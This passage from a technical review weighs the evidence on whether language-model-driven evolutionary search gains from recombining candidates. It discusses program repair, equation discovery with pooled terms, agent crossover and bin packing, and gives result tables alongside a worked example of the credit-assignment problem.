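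By this measure, 62% of the children were combinations with Llama 3.3, 36% with DeepSeek V3.1 and 20% with Kimi K2. Le and Van call this direct evidence that their method merges partial repairs, but the measure shows only that a child behaves like each of its parents in some respect, not that it inherited the behaviour from them. Suppose that only parent A passes tests 1 to 3 and only parent B passes tests 4 to 6. A child that passes only tests 1 and 4 counts as a combination, even though it fails four tests that its parents passed. A correct program that the model wrote from scratch, ignoring both parents, would also count.

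### Equation discovery at equal budgets

A designer can ask if showing parents to the model improves results, regardless of whether the child really combines them. Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, tested this on equation discovery, where a program has to find the formula that produced a set of measurements. Many formulas fit limited measurements, so the test is whether a formula still works outside the range it was fitted to.

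The experiment ran each method three times on each of 25 problems, for 75 runs per method. Every method had 100 calls to the same DeepSeek model in each run. The error in this table is the average squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so a perfect formula scores 0 and always guessing the average scores 1. A run counts as solved if the error is below 0.000001.

| Method | Median error | Runs solved |
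|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.049 | 16 of 75 |
| Evolution, with selected parents in the prompt | 0.045 | 16 of 75 |
| Several parents, with an instruction to combine their best parts | 0.200 | 11 of 75 |

Evolution did no better than independent sampling, and asking the model to combine parents gave a median error about four times as high. Invalid formulas can't explain this, because 98.7% of the combined formulas were valid. Evolution's prompts also contain earlier formulas, so with the same number of calls it uses, if anything, more computation than independent sampling, as in the token-matched comparison by Oved's group.

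Li concludes that the model doesn't recombine even when asked to. The experiment doesn't show this, because the model may have combined the wrong parts. The difference between 16 and 11 solved runs could also be due to chance, so the evidence that combining didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it hurt.

Li also reports that the quality of a run's first formulas predicted whether it would succeed. A randomly chosen successful run had better first formulas than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 96% of the time. This fits the idea that later rounds add little, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because an easy problem would produce both good first formulas and a successful run.

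### Pooling terms from many proposals

Li noticed that the right terms often appeared somewhere in a model's formulas even when no single formula contained them all. The paper's alternative, PTB-Search, therefore leaves the combining to an ordinary program:

1. Ask the model for 100 formulas, without showing it any earlier ones.
2. Split the formulas into the terms they add together and put these in a pool, along with some general-purpose terms.
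3. Search for the set of up to six terms that best predicts the measurements.
4. Stop, without any further generations.

For a set of terms S, the formula is

ŷ = β₀ + Σ β_j φ_j(x), summed over the terms j in S,

where x is the input, each φ_j is a term from the pool, and the β's are numbers that the program calculates by least squares. In one problem, the pool contained 74 terms, which form about 200 million sets of up to six. The program can't try them all, so it builds sets up gradually and keeps the most promising ones. The winning formula for that problem used three terms from the model's proposals and two general-purpose ones, and no single proposal contained all five.

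Across the 75 runs in the table, this method solved 50 and had a median error of about five in a billion. With a small Llama model, 73.2% of its formulas met the accuracy standard on a benchmark of 239 problems, compared with 49.2% for the best published result with the same model. It made 100 of the 1,000 calls the benchmark allows per problem.

More generations didn't help here either. Li fed the results through four further rounds, and the number of solved runs went from 50 to 47, 51, 51 and 51 after each round. A less careful way of repeating the process reduced the number from 50 to 38.

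The language model contributed less than these results suggest. In a larger test with the Llama model, the general-purpose terms alone solved 160 of 717 runs. Adding the model's terms lowered the median error but, with the same selection program, reduced the number solved to 135. The model's terms alone solved 76. Much of the method's success seems to come from least squares and a good stock of standard terms. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so it needs replication by others.

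### Experiments in which recombination helped

Le and Van found a benefit from crossover when they repaired 326 faulty programs. EvolRepair starts with six attempted repairs and runs for up to five rounds. In each round, it sorts the repairs into groups that pass similar tests and forms two further groups that mix them. It asks the model to write one new repair from each of the four groups, then makes three more by mutation, showing the model one repair and its failures. Here is the share of programs that a single run repaired completely, using DeepSeek V3.1:

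| Version | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Full system | 96.63% |
| Groups based on the number of tests passed | 96.03% |
| No crossover | 94.50% |
| Two parents at a time | 93.67% |
| Random groups | 93.67% |
| No mutation | 88.11% |

Removing crossover lowered the score by 2.13 percentage points, or about seven programs. But the full system makes up to 41 calls to the model, 20 of them for crossover. Le and Van don't say whether the version without crossover used those 20 calls for something else. If it didn't, the full system's extra attempts alone might explain the difference.

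Ordinary two-parent crossover did slightly worse than no crossover. This result is hard to reconcile with a general benefit from combining ideas and suggests that the choice of parents matters. Mutation, in which the model is told exactly how one repair failed, contributed about four times as much as crossover.

*GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model more evidence about the parents. The candidates are agents, here meaning programs that organise a language model's work on a task. The crossover prompt contains two agents and their scores, plus up to three successful and six failed runs of each, without the correct answers.

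One illustration uses the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once. For 1, 3, 4 and 6, an agent might answer 6 × 4, which equals 24 but leaves out 1 and 3. Both parents score 50%, and one checks that the answer equals 24. Given failed runs, the model writes a child that keeps this check and also checks that the answer uses every number once.

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the same search with and without the example runs. On school mathematics problems in several languages, the examples raised accuracy from 56.7% to 91.6%. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, they raised it only from 56.7% to 58.0%. The group thinks the examples helped much more with mathematics because repeated error messages showed that the agents were giving answers in the wrong format, which one change to the program could fix.

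This is good evidence that it helps to show a model how candidates fail, but much weaker evidence that it helps to combine candidates, because a model could correct the format after seeing a single parent. The decisive check in the Game of 24 example was also new. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test a version that saw the same examples but had only one parent.

The best evidence for recombination comes from Li, who also tested programs for online bin packing. Items arrive one at a time, and the program must put each in a bin before it sees the next, using as few bins as possible. On easy cases, no form of evolution was significantly better than independent sampling. The hard cases had three kinds of item sizes, with three runs for each:

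| Method | Calls per run | Average excess bins | Better or worse than sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 400 | 3.91% | |
| Evolution, with parents in the prompt | 400 | 3.57% | 5 better, 3 worse |
| Recombination from a stored population | 400 | 3.36% | 7 better, 0 worse |
| Two parents, with an instruction to combine them | 100 | 3.20% | 8 better, 0 worse |

The remaining comparisons were ties. If combining made no difference, eight wins and no losses, or the reverse, would happen less than 1% of the time. The combined programs also needed a quarter as many calls. But each method had just nine runs, with one model and one task, and Li had excluded six more runs because of billing and software errors.

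### Working out which parts are good

The credit assignment problem, which accounted for the difference between the real genetic algorithm and the ideal one on the Royal Road, helps reconcile these results. A score rates a whole candidate, but a model told to combine the best parts of two formulas can do so only if it can identify those parts.

The worth of a part may also depend on what accompanies it. Suppose the depot's owner wants a formula for the daily change in the number of parcels in storage, and has these records:

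| Day | Arrivals | Departures | Vans under repair | Change in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 31 | 29 | 3 | +2 |
| Tuesday | 29 | 31 | 1 | −2 |
| Wednesday | 11 | 9 | 2 | +2 |
| Thursday | 9 | 11 | 2 | −2 |

The right formula for the last column is arrivals minus departures, but a straight-line formula using only arrivals or only departures explains at most 1% of the column's variation. One using only vans under repair explains 50%. A program that rates each term separately and keeps the top two will therefore keep vans under repair and either arrivals or departures, which together explain only about 50%. A program that rates pairs of terms will find that arrivals and departures together explain 100%.

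We could instead measure a term's worth by removing it from the full set, but this fails when terms duplicate each other. It works for the table, where removing arrivals or departures halves the explained variation and removing the vans changes nothing. But if a camera at the gate also counted arrivals and got the same numbers, removing either arrival count would make no difference, so both would look worthless. Pools of terms from a language model contain many near-copies like this, because the model's proposals for the same problem tend to resemble one another.

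Li measured how much this matters by giving several selection programs the same pools of terms, with no further calls to the model. There were 717 runs, three for each of the 239 benchmark problems. The two programs that rated terms one at a time, by their contribution to the fit or by how consistently they were selected, solved 78 and 74 runs. Three programs that rated whole sets solved 165 to 169. An earlier set-based program solved 135, still far more than either program that rated terms individually. The paper's tiny p-values are too small because the three runs on each problem are not independent, but a twofold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

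Detailed test results can give a language model some of the missing information. Suppose that, out of ten tests, repairs A and C both pass tests 1 to 6 and repair B passes tests 5 to 10. All three score 60%, but only pairs that include B cover all ten tests. EvolRepair uses this information to choose groups of repairs, and GRAFT puts examples of success and failure in the prompt. In the equation experiment, by contrast, the model was told to find the best parts of formulas that had been selected by overall error.

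This may be why recombination failed in one place and seemed to help in the others, but the evidence is mixed. EvolRepair's score fell by only 0.6 points when it grouped repairs by the number of tests they passed, regardless of which tests. Li describes no such detailed feedback for the hard bin-packing cases, yet combining worked there too. Alternatively, a program's parts may be easier for a model to understand than the terms of an unfamiliar formula. A better experiment would compare one parent with two, each with and without examples of their behaviour, at equal cost. None of these studies tested all four conditions.

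Another approach is to score combinations directly during the search. *LLM-Driven Co-Evolutionary Automated Heuristic Design for Bi-Component Coupled Combinatorial Optimization* (Kuang, Deng et al., 2026) does this for problems such as the travelling thief, in which a thief chooses a route through several cities and which items to steal. A heavier load slows the thief down, so the route and the items can't be chosen well separately. The system keeps one population of programs for improving routes and another for choosing items. It tries them in pairs, records how much each pair improves the complete solution, and has a language model rewrite the best pair together.

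The designer still has to divide the problem into two parts in advance. The system also discards programs according to their individual scores, so it may lose one that works well only when combined with a program it has rarely been paired with. With ten programs of each kind, there are 100 pairs to score, and the number grows quickly if a solution has more parts. Li can compare thousands of sets because each comparison takes only a little arithmetic on data already available.
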